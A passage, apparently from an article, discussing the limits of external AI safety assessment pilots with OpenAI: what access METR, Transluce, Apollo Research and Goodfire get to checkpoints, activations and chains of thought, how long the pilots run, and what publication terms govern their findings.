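Access to a checkpoint doesn't always include access to its activations. METR's terms mention sampling from checkpoints, which means running them and collecting the outputs. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* mentions neither weights nor activations, and says that the access is not comparable to an employee's. Raw chains of thought are valuable because they may contain reasoning that users never see, but they are also outputs.

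The pilots are also short. Transluce has six weeks, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working for four months. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what OpenAI had promised.

The publication terms also affect what the public learns. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Transluce can say publicly which access requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Goodfire, the only assessor whose stated task is to analyse model internals, will publish some of what it learns, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks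 a lot like contract work.
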